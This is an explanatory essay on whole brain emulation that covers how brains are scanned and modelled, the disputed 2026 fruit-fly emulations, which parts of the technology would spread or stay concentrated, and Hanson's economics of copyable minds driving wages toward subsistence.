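# Broad Diffusion or Centralized Control of Brain Emulation Technology

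## What is brain emulation, and what would it mean to spread or centralize it?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as software. In rough terms, the idea is to scan one brain in detail and build from the scan a program faithful enough to behave as that brain would have. This description follows Sandberg and Bostrom's report *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the usual starting point for definitions. One running copy of such a mind is called an emulation, an "upload" or an "em". Nobody has emulated a human brain, and neuroscientists spent much of 2026 arguing about whether a company had emulated a fly's.

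People who take the prospect of brain emulation seriously disagree about who should have the technology. Some favour diffusion, with many independent people and organisations having it. Others favour centralized control, where one body decides who may scan brains and who may copy and run the emulated minds.

### From a living brain to a running program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and building a model that is then connected to a body.

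Researchers have to record neural activity while the animal is alive. Electrodes detect individual spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send each other, but only from hundreds or a few thousand cells at a time. Fluorescent dyes and proteins show activity in far more cells, up to about a million in a mouse, but usually too slowly to resolve single spikes. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and watch what changes, which is useful because many different models often fit passive recordings equally well. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best efforts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*.

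Technicians map a brain after death. They fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, normally with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Electron microscopy shows clearly which cells touch, but it is poor at showing the molecules that determine how strongly one cell affects another.

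Then each neuron on the map needs a rule for how it behaves. The rule in common use that takes the least computation is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron. Incoming signals raise the neuron's voltage, which leaks back towards rest, and if the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. More detailed equations model the ion channels in the cell's membrane. Modellers adjust the unknown values until the simulated cells fire like the recorded ones. Where there are no recordings, they have to guess from anatomy. Finally, they give the model senses and muscles, in a robot or a virtual world, and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

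Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that emulating a brain does not require understanding it as a whole. A complete list of the parts, plus the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, should be enough, even if nobody can explain why a given patch of cortex is laid out as it is. No one has confirmed this hypothesis for any animal.

Researchers are still far from emulating a human brain. As of late 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse (the junction between two neurons) was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. On the report's companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues (2025) estimate that a human-scale model would need about 10 exaflops (10<sup>19</sup> operations a second) of computing power and one to three petabytes of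 memory. The Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle whose investigator Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the report, said in May 2026 that full fly and zebrafish emulations might take three to eight years and a human one probably a few decades. These are informed guesses, since no finished emulation exists to extrapolate from.

### What makes an emulation different from a good imitation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation mathematically. They model a brain as a system whose state *x* changes by a rule *f* as inputs *I* arrive, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and whose behaviour is a function of that state. A program simulates the brain if the same inputs produce the same behaviour, within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its internal rule is also *f*, though its states may be labelled differently. Because real brains are noisy and probably chaotic,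 Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to diverge from its original as long as it stays within the range of paths the original might have followed.

A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation in this sense. The diary doesn't contain enough information to determine what the writer's brain was like. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. If asked about it, the model will most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation would find the memory, or report that it had none, because it would have the structure that stored the memory.

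Both are computer files, though, and most of the political and economic argument about emulation starts from that fact. An operator can pause an emulation by no longer updating its state, and save it by writing that state to disk. Starting a second copy from the same file produces two minds with the same past, which diverge as they have different experiences. Hanson gives the standard case in *The Age of Em*, his book on an economy of emulations, where an operator trains one emulation to do a job and then copies it a million times. The saved state from which such copies start is called a template, and all the emulations descended from one scanned person form a copy family.

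Speed is more speculative. Faster hardware would step through the model more quickly, giving an emulation more subjective time per day. Michael Andregg, whose company is discussed next, notes that transistors switch about a billion times faster than neurons, but this compares components rather than whole emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues find that a model of a mammal's brain strains today's machines even at normal speed, mostly because of memory and the links between chips.

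### The fruit fly of March 2026

On 8 March 2026 Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, published an announcement titled *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom and then eating, next to a flickering cloud of neurons. Andregg put its "behavior accuracy" at 91% but did not explain how it was measured. His co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross went further, calling the result "a copy of a biological brain" (quoted in Gizmodo).

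Two days later the company published a more careful technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). What the team copied was the wiring of the central brain: about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses from a published connectome, run as leaky integrate-and-fire units in a model that Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, had published with colleagues in 2024. The body was also an existing product, a physics model called NeuroMechFly. The loop between them runs every 15 milliseconds:

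- An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
- The brain model computes its response.
- The program reads a small set of "descending" neurons, the cells that carry commands from brain to body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "walk forward" or "turn".
- The body moves, which changes what the fly senses.

The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. The walking came from controllers already trained to imitate real flies. The company concedes that the visual activity in the video is "somewhat decorative" and has little effect on what the simulated fly does. It also concedes that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Andregg noted that the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories.

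*No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a Substack essay that appeared within two weeks, argues that the copied brain had little left to do. In a real fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn a command like "forward" into coordinated steps, and Eon's model had none of them. The essay argues that a three-line script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. That seems a fair criticism of the video as evidence, though it leaves open whether something interesting was happening inside the brain model. Shiu more or less agreed, telling The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that Eon's creation is "not a full blown copy of a fly" for its article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

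### The worm that walked like a fly

Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington built the sphinx in that headline. They used an artificial neural network to connect the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs, to a virtual fly body. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for getting closer to a target, until the body walked like a fly. Since a worm's brain has no knowledge of how to use six legs, that knowledge must have come from the trained network.

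The journal eLife published *The digital sphinx* with comments from its reviewers, who supported the warning but wanted more from the experiment. The team had suggested that a randomly connected network would do as well as the worm's, but had not tested this. One reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the training may have found a usable rhythm in the worm's circuit, and that a harder task such as visual navigation might have failed. The experiment shows that convincing behaviour is weak evidence of a faithful copy whenever a trained or hand-built component sits between the brain and the body, but it doesn't prove that wiring is irrelevant.

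An episode from the autumn makes the same point with an actual fly connectome. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran a newer map that includes the nerve cord, and trained nothing. Their fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of mazes. When they shuffled the wiring, it reached 18%. That looked like the control experiment everyone had asked for. In November Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the setup for *The cyborg fly* and found that a hand-written rule, which slowed the legs on the side with the stronger smell, was doing the navigating. The brain contributed one number that set the rule's strength. With that number held fixed, the intact network reached 23.5 of 32 sources and a shuffled one 22.9. (The rebuild was not exact. Its intact fly scored below the original's in the first place.)

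Muñoz Arias found that the fly's measured wiring produced some reflexes without engineered help. It extended the proboscis in response to sugar and stiffened a leg when something pushed it, and the leg reflex persisted in 39 of 40 versions of the simulated muscles and motors. It did not produce coordinated walking or stable flight. Measured wiring therefore seems to reproduce some of a fly's behavior, but not yet all of it.

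Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, concludes that a test of an emulation has to examine the circuits inside the model as well as its outputs. Researchers can at least compare a fly emulation's circuits with recordings from other flies. This check would be much harder for a human emulation, but anyone who wanted to license emulations, count them or give them legal rights would need one.

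### Four things to spread or hold back

Brain emulation technology consists of several things that different people could own. Robin Hanson, an economist, lists three requirements in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*: cheap computers, sufficiently detailed brain scans, and models of every kind of brain cell. The saved minds themselves are a fourth thing that someone could own.

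**Scanning equipment** includes the microscopes, the slicing machines and the skill to use them. Whoever has it decides which people become emulations. Neuroscientists are already trying to spread the equipment for scanning animal brains. *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes one such project.

**Emulation software** is the set of cell models and the code that runs them. Much of this software is public for flies, and after a male fly's connectome was released in 2026, hobbyists soon began connecting it to video games. Mineault (2026) examined these projects in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that in most of those whose code he could find, the connectome wasn't really controlling the game.

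**Templates** are the saved minds. A person who has one needs no scanner, because the expensive part is over.

**Compute** is the hardware and running time. A template without it is an inert file.

Some parts of the technology can be widely available while others are tightly controlled. For example, a government could let anyone download the software but ration access to data centres, or a company could sell an emulation's work by the hour without releasing the template.

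Under full diffusion, an accountant in Nairobi might arrange for a local clinic to scan her brain when she dies. The software is a free download, and her emulation keeps its own template file. It rents space on a commercial cloud, runs forty copies of itself in tax season, and licenses the template to a firm in Jakarta that starts ten thousand more on its own machines. Hundreds of clinics offer such scans, and no register records who is running which emulations. None of this required permission, and the template can't be recalled once it has been shared.

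Under full central control, one agency owns every scanner that can handle a human brain, keeps the software secret and stores all the templates. The agency might be a company, a national government or an international body. The accountant applies for a scan, and the agency accepts or refuses her. The firm in Jakarta orders accounting work but never receives a file. The agency runs the copies in its own data centre, where it can pause or delete any of them. Both pictures are invented extremes, and most real proposals fall between them.

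The danger with the agency is concentration risk, where the holder of a powerful technology may gain power over everyone else. An agency that chooses which minds exist could staff itself with copies of people it picked for their loyalty. Capture occurs when one person or group gets control of the technology and uses it for private ends without any effective check. The danger in the accountant's world is proliferation risk, where a technology in many hands leads to misuse, theft or harmful competition. Someone could steal her template and run it against her will, or rival firms could start so many copies that an accountant's pay falls to the cost of the electricity and hardware needed to run a copy.

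## Which parts of the technology would spread easily, and which would stay in few hands?

The accountant's story depends on a clinic in Nairobi being able to afford a human brain scan, which is its least plausible part. Her free software is much more plausible. Scanning, software, templates and compute have very different prices. For each, the cost of the second unit matters as much as the cost of the first, because it determines how many people can adopt the technology after the first user.

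### Scanning a brain

Mapping neurons has become far cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first map of the worm *C. elegans*, from 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. The cost fell because microscopes became faster and software took over tracing that people once did by hand.

But a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at $100 each the map would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, calculates that mapping a whole brain for about $1 billion would require a cost of $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. The cost per neuron has fallen about 165-fold since 1986. The human target requires another 10,000-fold drop, and from a worse starting point, since mammals' neurons are larger and more branched. A person needs 20 to 30 minutes to check the software's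 tracing of one fly neuron, but can need 40 hours for a mouse neuron.

Cost estimates for mapping a whole mouse brain have already fallen sharply. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million, human checking would cost another $7–21 billion, and the project would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years would be enough. He is counting on three advances. One technique swells the tissue to twenty times its size, so that light microscopes can replace electron microscopes. Protein "barcodes" give each neuron its own colour. PATHFINDER, a Google program, cuts human checking about 80-fold by his account.

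The 80-fold saving alone would reduce Wellcome's checking costs to roughly $90–260 million. Adding Wellcome's imaging costs brings the total to $290–560 million, and Schons himself puts a first mouse map in the "low hundreds of millions" elsewhere in the essay. The $100 million figure therefore also depends on cheaper imaging, and is probably the optimistic end of his range. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, and the main demonstration of the barcodes covered about a fifty-thousandth of one.

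Schons also separates the first map of a species from later ones, assuming that software takes over nearly all the checking:

| Brain | Neurons | First map | Each later map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | already exists | low hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Mouse | 70 million | low hundreds of millions | tens of millions |
| Human | 86 billion | about $100 billion | tens of billions |

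The human row is just the mouse row multiplied by about a thousand. Later maps are cheaper because the laboratory already owns the microscopes and pays only for tissue processing, storage and computing. For flies, that discount brings the price within reach of an ordinary research grant. For humans it hardly changes who can pay. A second map at tens of billions of dollars is still a project for a large state or one of the richest companies, and Zanichelli and colleagues suggest a coalition of governments, philanthropists and industry on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. (Schons's optimistic budget for a complete human emulation is also "tens of billions", by the late 2040s. That is less than his extrapolated price for the first map alone, so he must expect mapping to get cheaper still. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher.)

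Even that money might not buy a copy of a particular person. Schons expects researchers to pool data from many brains, so the first human-scale models would not have any one person's memories or personality. Copying a chosen individual would be a further step, and he does not estimate what it would cost.

### Sharing the microscopes

Some scanning equipment is already fairly cheap. One light microscope for swollen tissue costs $175,000 to $250,000 and can image a mouse brain in a day per colour channel, but its resolution is much too coarse to trace every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a mouse brain finely enough to do that would take 40 to 50 of today's fast electron microscopes five years.

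Davi Bock, a neuroscientist whose laboratory took the images behind the first full map of an adult fly's brain, is trying to give more people access to such imaging equipment. He directs a five-year, $19 million observatory funded by the US National Science Foundation. The University of Vermont's *UVM Launches $19 Million National Observatory to Unlock Secrets of Neurobiology* describes the imaging capability as "now concentrated in a handful of specialized laboratories" and the goal as opening it to scientists across the country. Flavin (2026) reports in *UVM receives $19M grant to build a national neuroscience observatory* that about $16 million goes to Bock in Vermont and $3 million to the University of California San Diego. The plans include imaging mouse brains, shark eyes, parasites and, eventually, the human brain. Bock told The Transmitter that he wants to take on smaller projects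 at the request of researchers who lack the equipment.

This spreads the use of scanners without spreading their ownership. A shark biologist gets her images, but the observatory decides whose samples are scanned. That control raises no concern in shark research. With human brains, the same arrangement would resemble the central agency described earlier, at least for scanning, because many customers would depend on one organization for access. Another project, led by Aravi Samuel, comes closer to real diffusion. According to Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory, the team wants to make electron microscopy cheap enough for every neuroscience laboratory to use.

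The funding also comes from few sources. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started a $150 million programme of 11 brain-mapping projects. The agency's priorities changed in early 2025, which seems to have hit the largest of the well-known projects, a $33 million effort led from Harvard to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the technical work appears to be continuing without the agency's support.

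### When the fly became a file

Mapping the male fruit fly's connectome took a lot of scarce equipment and labour. The scientists cut one fly's nervous system into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* from UKRI, Britain's public research funder. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe a decade-long partnership between Google and the Janelia research campus in Virginia, in which people spent years checking and labelling the neurons. The map includes the nerve cord and has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections.

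HHMI Janelia's images and connection tables cost almost nothing to use. Anyone can download them under a CC-BY licence, which lets people copy, alter or sell the data if they credit the source.

The finished version came out on 3 September 2026. Two days later Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a simulated fly in the game Minecraft, according to Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026). On 6 September the software engineer Alex Wormuth posted a version for the shooting game Doom. Each frame of the game stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and a program translates the resulting activity into key presses. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells in the hope that the model will learn. Jessica Paquette posted a version for Super Mario 64 the next day. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) reports that Wormuth and Paquette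 both published their code, and that Paquette's clip shows Mario flying repeatedly into a wall. By 10 September there was also a version for the rhythm game Beat Saber, according to *Google mapped the brain and nervous system of a fruit fly* (Bentley, 2026). Others had the fly park cars and slice kebabs.

These people needed no laboratory and little expertise. Paquette described her project as "literally 100% vibe coded with GPT Astra", meaning that an AI model wrote the program from her instructions. Anyone who had downloaded the map could pass it on, and Janelia has no practical way to take it back. Files and software can therefore spread very fast once their owner publishes them.

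Publication doesn't fully explain the craze, because Janelia had put a nearly finished version of the same map online eleven months earlier, in October 2025. The September publicity probably mattered more than the licence, and better coding tools may have helped.

The episode is much weaker evidence about human scans. The hobbyists relied on scans from a few well-funded institutions that were able to make them and wanted to give them away. A company that had spent tens of billions of dollars on a human scan would have strong reasons to keep it to itself. A fly's brain is also small enough to emulate on home gaming hardware, and the wiring diagram that spread so quickly is much less than a working mind.

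### What Eon released and what it kept

Eon Systems, the company with the disputed fly, released part of its work. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had put the code for its brain model on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Most of that was Shiu's 2024 model, which was public already. The new part, the link between the brain model and the simulated body, remained unreleased. (The 2024 model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, which may be where Andregg's unexplained 91% came from.)

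This is ordinary commercial behaviour, and human emulation software might well divide in the same way. The equations for a model neuron are in textbooks, but the numbers that go into them have to come from experiments, and Schons considers getting those data harder than the computing. One dataset that combines the activity and wiring of a single larval zebrafish, with recordings from 70,000 neurons, has cost more than $10 million since 2019 and is still being checked. A company could publish its equations and describe itself as open while keeping the fitted numbers secret.

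The software, though secret, would still be a file. A rival without it might have to repeat experiments costing many millions of dollars, while an employee or customer who had it could copy it for almost nothing. The software could stay secret for years, but a single leak would make it available to anyone who wanted it.

### How portable a template would be

Of all the parts of the technology, a template has the largest gap in cost between the first copy and the second. The first requires scanning and modelling, which would cost perhaps tens of billions of dollars, while the second requires only the disks to store it.

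If the saved state of a human emulation is about as large as the memory needed to run it, one to three petabytes, it would fill between 34 and 100 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. Sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take between nine days and four weeks. This would be routine for a company but awkward for a lone hobbyist, and a thief would have to avoid notice while copying the data.

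The finished mind could fit in a van, but the raw images would probably stay near the microscopes because they take up so much more storage. Zanichelli and colleagues put the images of one human brain at 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, roughly a million times the size of the template. Even the best compression they cite, 128-fold, would leave at least 15 exabytes, enough to fill half a million of the same hard drives.

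### What an hour of emulation would cost

Someone who receives a template still needs the hardware to run it. Schons estimates that a model using the simplest possible neurons would need about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human. GPUs are the chips that run most AI models. The H100, a widely rented Nvidia chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20,000 of them have 1.6 petabytes, which is near the low end of what a human model needs.

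H100s have a going rate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 per chip for actual transactions in mid-October, against a median advertised price of $3.53. At the lower price:

20,000 chips × $2.74 = $54,800 an hour

Running one emulation around the clock for a year would cost $480 million. Suppose a skilled worker costs $50 an hour. The emulation would cost about 1,100 times as much per hour, or 1,400 times at the advertised price. For the emulation to cost the same as the worker, the rent on a chip would have to fall to a quarter of a cent an hour. That is about ten halvings, which would take twenty years if costs halve every two years and thirty if they halve every three.

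This estimate could be too high, because newer chips have more memory (Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes), so fewer would be needed, and a large buyer would get a discount or build its own data centre. It could also be much too low, because it covers only the simplest neurons and assumes better hardware than anyone has used for such a model. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, with far fewer connections than a real brain and wiring guessed from an MRI scan. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, mainly because of delays in communication between the chips. If the rented cluster were that slow, an hour of emulated thought would cost $6.6 million. That is about 130,000 times an hourly wage of $50, so the cost would have to halve about seventeen times to match it.

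Those delays between chips also affect who could run an emulation. EconoTimes' sample of advertised prices came from 34 providers, so almost anyone can rent a few GPUs. But a customer could not run a working human emulation by renting a few from each provider, because messages between sites would be even slower. The chips need to sit together with very fast links. At today's prices, only governments and large technology companies could afford that, even if the template is free. This restriction would disappear if the same job later fit on a rack or a desk.

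### Asking which part is open

On these figures, scanning and compute tend to concentrate because they need expensive machines in particular places, while software and templates tend to leak. Neither "open" nor "closed" therefore describes the technology as a whole well. The male fly's map is open, though very few laboratories could have made it. Bock's observatory will serve many users under a single management. Eon's brain model is public, but the component that made the company's video possible was not.

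Publishing the code for human emulation would do little for an accountant in Nairobi who could afford neither a scan nor a computing cluster. A government that wanted central control could find and inspect microscopes and data centres, but once a template leaked, anyone with a copy would only need to pay for the compute to run it.

The order in which prices fall also matters. If compute becomes cheap while scanning still costs billions, anyone might be able to run an emulation, but hardly anyone could afford to be scanned. There could then be a great many emulations derived from very few people.

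## Why would free copying push wages down to subsistence?

At today's rental prices, an hour of emulated thought would cost about $54,800, so an emulated lawyer would be too expensive to compete with a human one. The economic argument, which Robin Hanson made in 1994, applies once that cost drops below a human wage. If anyone may copy themselves, he argued, pay in every job an emulation can do should fall until it roughly covers the hardware, energy and communication a copy needs to keep running. This subsistence wage could be far below what a human needs for food and rent.

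### One lawyer and her copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer who is indifferent to whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, spouse and paintings, while the copy would start with nothing. Hanson thinks she would plausibly agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living, which depends on whether a contract lawyer's pay covers some minimum standard of living.

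The copy can even pay for her own hardware by borrowing the money and repaying it from her wages. If the wage is high enough, she would still rather exist with the debt than not exist. Hanson notes that the deal might be more like a joint investment than a simple loan, and that the original could be the investor.

Suppose a contract lawyer earns $120,000 a year, and running a copy of her costs $20,000 a year, including repayments on its hardware. She thinks a copy's life is worth starting only if it has at least $10,000 a year left after those costs. At the current wage, a copy would have $90,000 more than that, so she agrees to one copy, then another. The extra lawyers bring down the price of contract work, and she keeps agreeing to new copies until the wage falls to $30,000.

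An emulated lawyer might hesitate to copy herself, since every copy competes with her. In Hanson's account, the lowest wage at which she would copy herself already reflects both her dislike of the competition and her pleasure in her copies' company. But refusing to copy herself protects her wage only if every other emulated lawyer refuses too.

A few emulations willing to be copied are therefore enough to push wages down. Hanson explains in a footnote that "a few" means enough that they can't successfully conspire to keep wages high. In an ordinary labour market, a handful of people who will work for very little hardly affect the wage because each can fill only one job, but copies of a single emulation can fill all of them. The contract lawyer's copies need no childhood or law school, and their number can grow as fast as factories produce hardware. Eventually there are more contract lawyers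 than before, many of the old ones have lost their work, and a large fraction of the total are copies of one woman.

The same thing can happen in trades that no emulation has learned yet. If the wage would cover the cost of learning the trade, someone can borrow to make and train a copy, then copy the trained emulation. Hanson gave a formula in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* The wage for each type of job falls to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Two million dollars of training comes to $2 each for a million copies, but $200,000 each for ten. Pay in small specialities could therefore stay well above the cost of hardware.

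Hanson also expected several obstacles that would slow the fall in wages without changing the level wages finally reach. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so he thought janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. A million nearly identical minds might be bad at creative work, and employers would need time to absorb new workers.

### Where the fall stops

Emulations' values could stop wages from falling, because at some point no capable emulation thinks another copy is worth making at the going rate. In the example, the lawyer reaches that point at $30,000, and the wage would stay there if everyone shared her standards. But if a colleague is willing to make copies for only $2,000 above running costs, her copies undercut the others, the wage drops to $22,000, and the first lawyer stops copying herself.

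Because copying passes on a person's values almost perfectly, Hanson expects each round of competition to favour the capable people who most value life even when it is hard. Investors would speed this up by looking for such people, because they are the most likely to repay a loan. He concludes that the values of a few extreme individuals would soon dominate.

Wages then keep falling to subsistence, the point where any further cut in an emulation's living standard would reduce her output so much that she couldn't afford even the lower standard. Hanson does not expect emulations to become as poor as possible. Those who copied themselves only because they liked having copies would multiply for a while and then lose out to those who invested more carefully. Most comforts would disappear, except leisure that improved an emulation's work enough to cover its cost.

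The wage floor can also fall. The $20,000 in the example assumes that a copy occupies her hardware all day, including while she rests. Hanson told io9 that a copy who works eight hours and then ends would need only a third as much hardware per hour worked. If enough emulations accepted ending after one shift, the cost of a year's work would drop to about $6,700, and emulations who insisted on resting and continuing to live would have to compete with that lower cost.

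Hanson's prediction is a little less stark in his later book, *The Age of Em*. He expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available. In the example, "near subsistence" could therefore mean a wage of up to $80,000.

The claim about values is probably the most speculative part of the argument, because Hanson reasons from Darwinian selection and nobody has observed selection among minds that reproduce by copying. But he needs very few suitable people. If one person in ten million were both highly productive and content with such a life, about 800 of them would be alive today.

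### What happens to a whole economy

So far this is an argument about individual trades. In a later paper Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, took a standard model of economic growth and added machine workers to it:

*Y* = *A* *L*<sup>α</sup> *K*<sup>β</sup> *M*<sup>γ</sup>, with *L* = *H* + *U*

*Y* is output and *A* is the general level of technology. *M* is ordinary computers, and *K* is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how much each input matters, so with α = 0.25, 1% more labour yields about 0.25% more output. Labour *L* is human workers *H* plus machine minds *U*, so the model treats an emulation as a perfect replacement for a person.

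While machine minds cost too much to build, *U* is zero and the wage equals α*Y*/*H*. It rises as output per person rises, which matches recent history. Meanwhile computers get cheaper. Eventually a machine mind earns its investor as much as an ordinary computer of the same price, and people start building them. From then on investors buy whichever pays better, until both pay the same:

*Y*<sub>L</sub> = *Y*<sub>M</sub>

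Here *Y*<sub>L</sub> is what one more worker adds to output, which in a competitive market is the wage, and *Y*<sub>M</sub> is what one more computer adds. This condition ties wages to the price of computers, because what a computer adds has to cover the interest on its price and its loss of value. If computers cost *P*, the interest rate is *I* and prices fall at a rate *p*, then *Y*<sub>M</sub> = (*I* + *p*)*P*.

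For example, suppose computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of about 35% a year, and the interest rate is 5%. A machine that costs $100,000 must earn $40,000 a year to cover interest and its falling price. Two years later it costs $50,000 and needs to earn only $20,000 a year, so the wage for the same work, whether or not a human does it, also falls to $20,000. Interest rates would probably be much higher in a fast-growing economy, which would raise both figures, but the wage would still halve every two years as long as the interest rate held steady.

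Hanson then puts in numbers he considers conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with the human population growing 1.5% a year, general technology improving 1% a year, and computer prices halving every two years. Before machine minds, annual growth is

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

Once people build machine minds, labour gets cheaper along with computers. The 0.25 that belonged to slow-growing human labour joins the 0.02 for computers, and growth becomes

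(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

The economy used to double every 16 years and now doubles every 18 months. Over ten years at these rates, output grows about 90-fold while the wage falls to 1/32 of what it was. Both can happen because the number of working minds grows about 2,900-fold, so total pay keeps up with output but is split among far more workers.

The switch in this version is abrupt. Hanson also modeled a gradual version, in which computers take over jobs starting with those where humans have the smallest advantage. Wages rise for a long time before they fall, because a computer that does one job makes the people in the remaining jobs more valuable. The last part can still go quickly, and in one of his examples machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years.

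These growth rates follow from the assumptions and have no record of success as forecasts. To show that they weren't absurd, Hanson cited his own projection from historical trends, in which the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. He said the uncertainty was large, and the change hasn't happened.

### Why some people would get richer anyway

People can earn income from capital as well as from wages. In Hanson's model, a person who keeps a fixed share of all capital, including a share of the machine minds or of the debts they owe, has an income that grows as fast as the economy.

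A worker might earn $50,000 a year from her job and $5,000 from investments when the first machine minds start work. Ten years later, on Hanson's numbers, her job pays about $1,600 a year and her investments bring in about $450,000, provided she reinvested enough to keep her share. A neighbour with the same job but no investments has only the $1,600. The neighbour's position is more common, since most people's main asset is their ability to work.

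Hanson foresaw this in 1994 and advised readers to diversify. He suggested that financial institutions let people exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds before those wages lost their value. He claimed that almost everyone could gain, but that also requires a large part of the emulations' pay to reach human investors as loan repayments, and he conceded that political systems often fail to make such bargains.

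Human wages could also hold up if customers wanted some services only from humans, perhaps because being waited on by a real person carried status. In Hanson's example, if such jobs kept labour's exponent for humans at 0.05 instead of zero, the economy would double every 27 months rather than every 18, and human wages would rise with output per person. But humans' share of output would fall from 25% to 5%, so their wages would need between five and six years of that growth to return to the old level. Emulations' pay would still follow the price of computers.

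### What ownership changes

Everything above assumes that many separate people can decide to make copies. An example with invented numbers shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose a day's work in some trade sells for 100 − *N* dollars, where *N* is the number of emulations working in it, and running one emulation costs $10 a day.

With free copying, people add copies as long as a day's work brings in more than $10. They stop at 90 copies, when the price of a day's work has fallen to $10.

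A single owner would make fewer copies, because each extra copy lowers the price of all the others. Her daily profit is (100 − *N* − 10) × *N*, which is highest at 45 copies, where the price is $55.

Between these cases, suppose *n* equal owners compete, and each chooses how many copies to run while taking the others' numbers as given. Each runs 90/(*n* + 1) copies, and the price is 10 + 90/(*n* + 1). "Buyers' gain" in the table is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

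| Who can copy | Copies at work | Price of a day's work | Owners' daily profit | Buyers' daily gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One owner | 45 | $55 | $2,025 | $1,013 |
| Two owners | 60 | $40 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Five owners | 75 | $25 | $1,125 | $2,813 |
| Nine owners | 81 | $19 | $729 | $3,281 |
| Anyone | 90 | $10 | $0 | $4,050 |

In the top row, buyers pay $55 for an emulation's work, more than five times its cost, but the emulation may receive none of the surplus. An owner who controls the template and the hardware can spend $10 to run each copy and keep the other $45. The emulations then live exactly as they would under free copying, and there are half as many of them.

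Emulations would do better if they owned themselves. Hanson suggested that some copy families might decide centrally how many copies to make, to control prices. A family with no competitors in its trade would also choose 45 copies and a price of $55, but each copy would keep the $45. High wages for emulations therefore require both a limit on copying and a rule that gives emulations a claim on the proceeds. A central authority might limit copying without giving them that claim.

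Human workers in the same trade earn more if a single owner controls the emulations. They can charge whatever the emulations' work sells for, which is $55 a day under a single owner and $10 under free copying.

Ownership also affects whether enslaving emulations is profitable. Hanson told io9 that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence, and that higher wages enticed slavers. The bottom row of the table fits his argument, since a copy produces $10 of work and costs $10 to run, which leaves no profit. In the top row, however, an owned copy yields $45 a day. Restricting the supply of emulations would therefore make owning them profitable, which weakens the case that central control would protect them.

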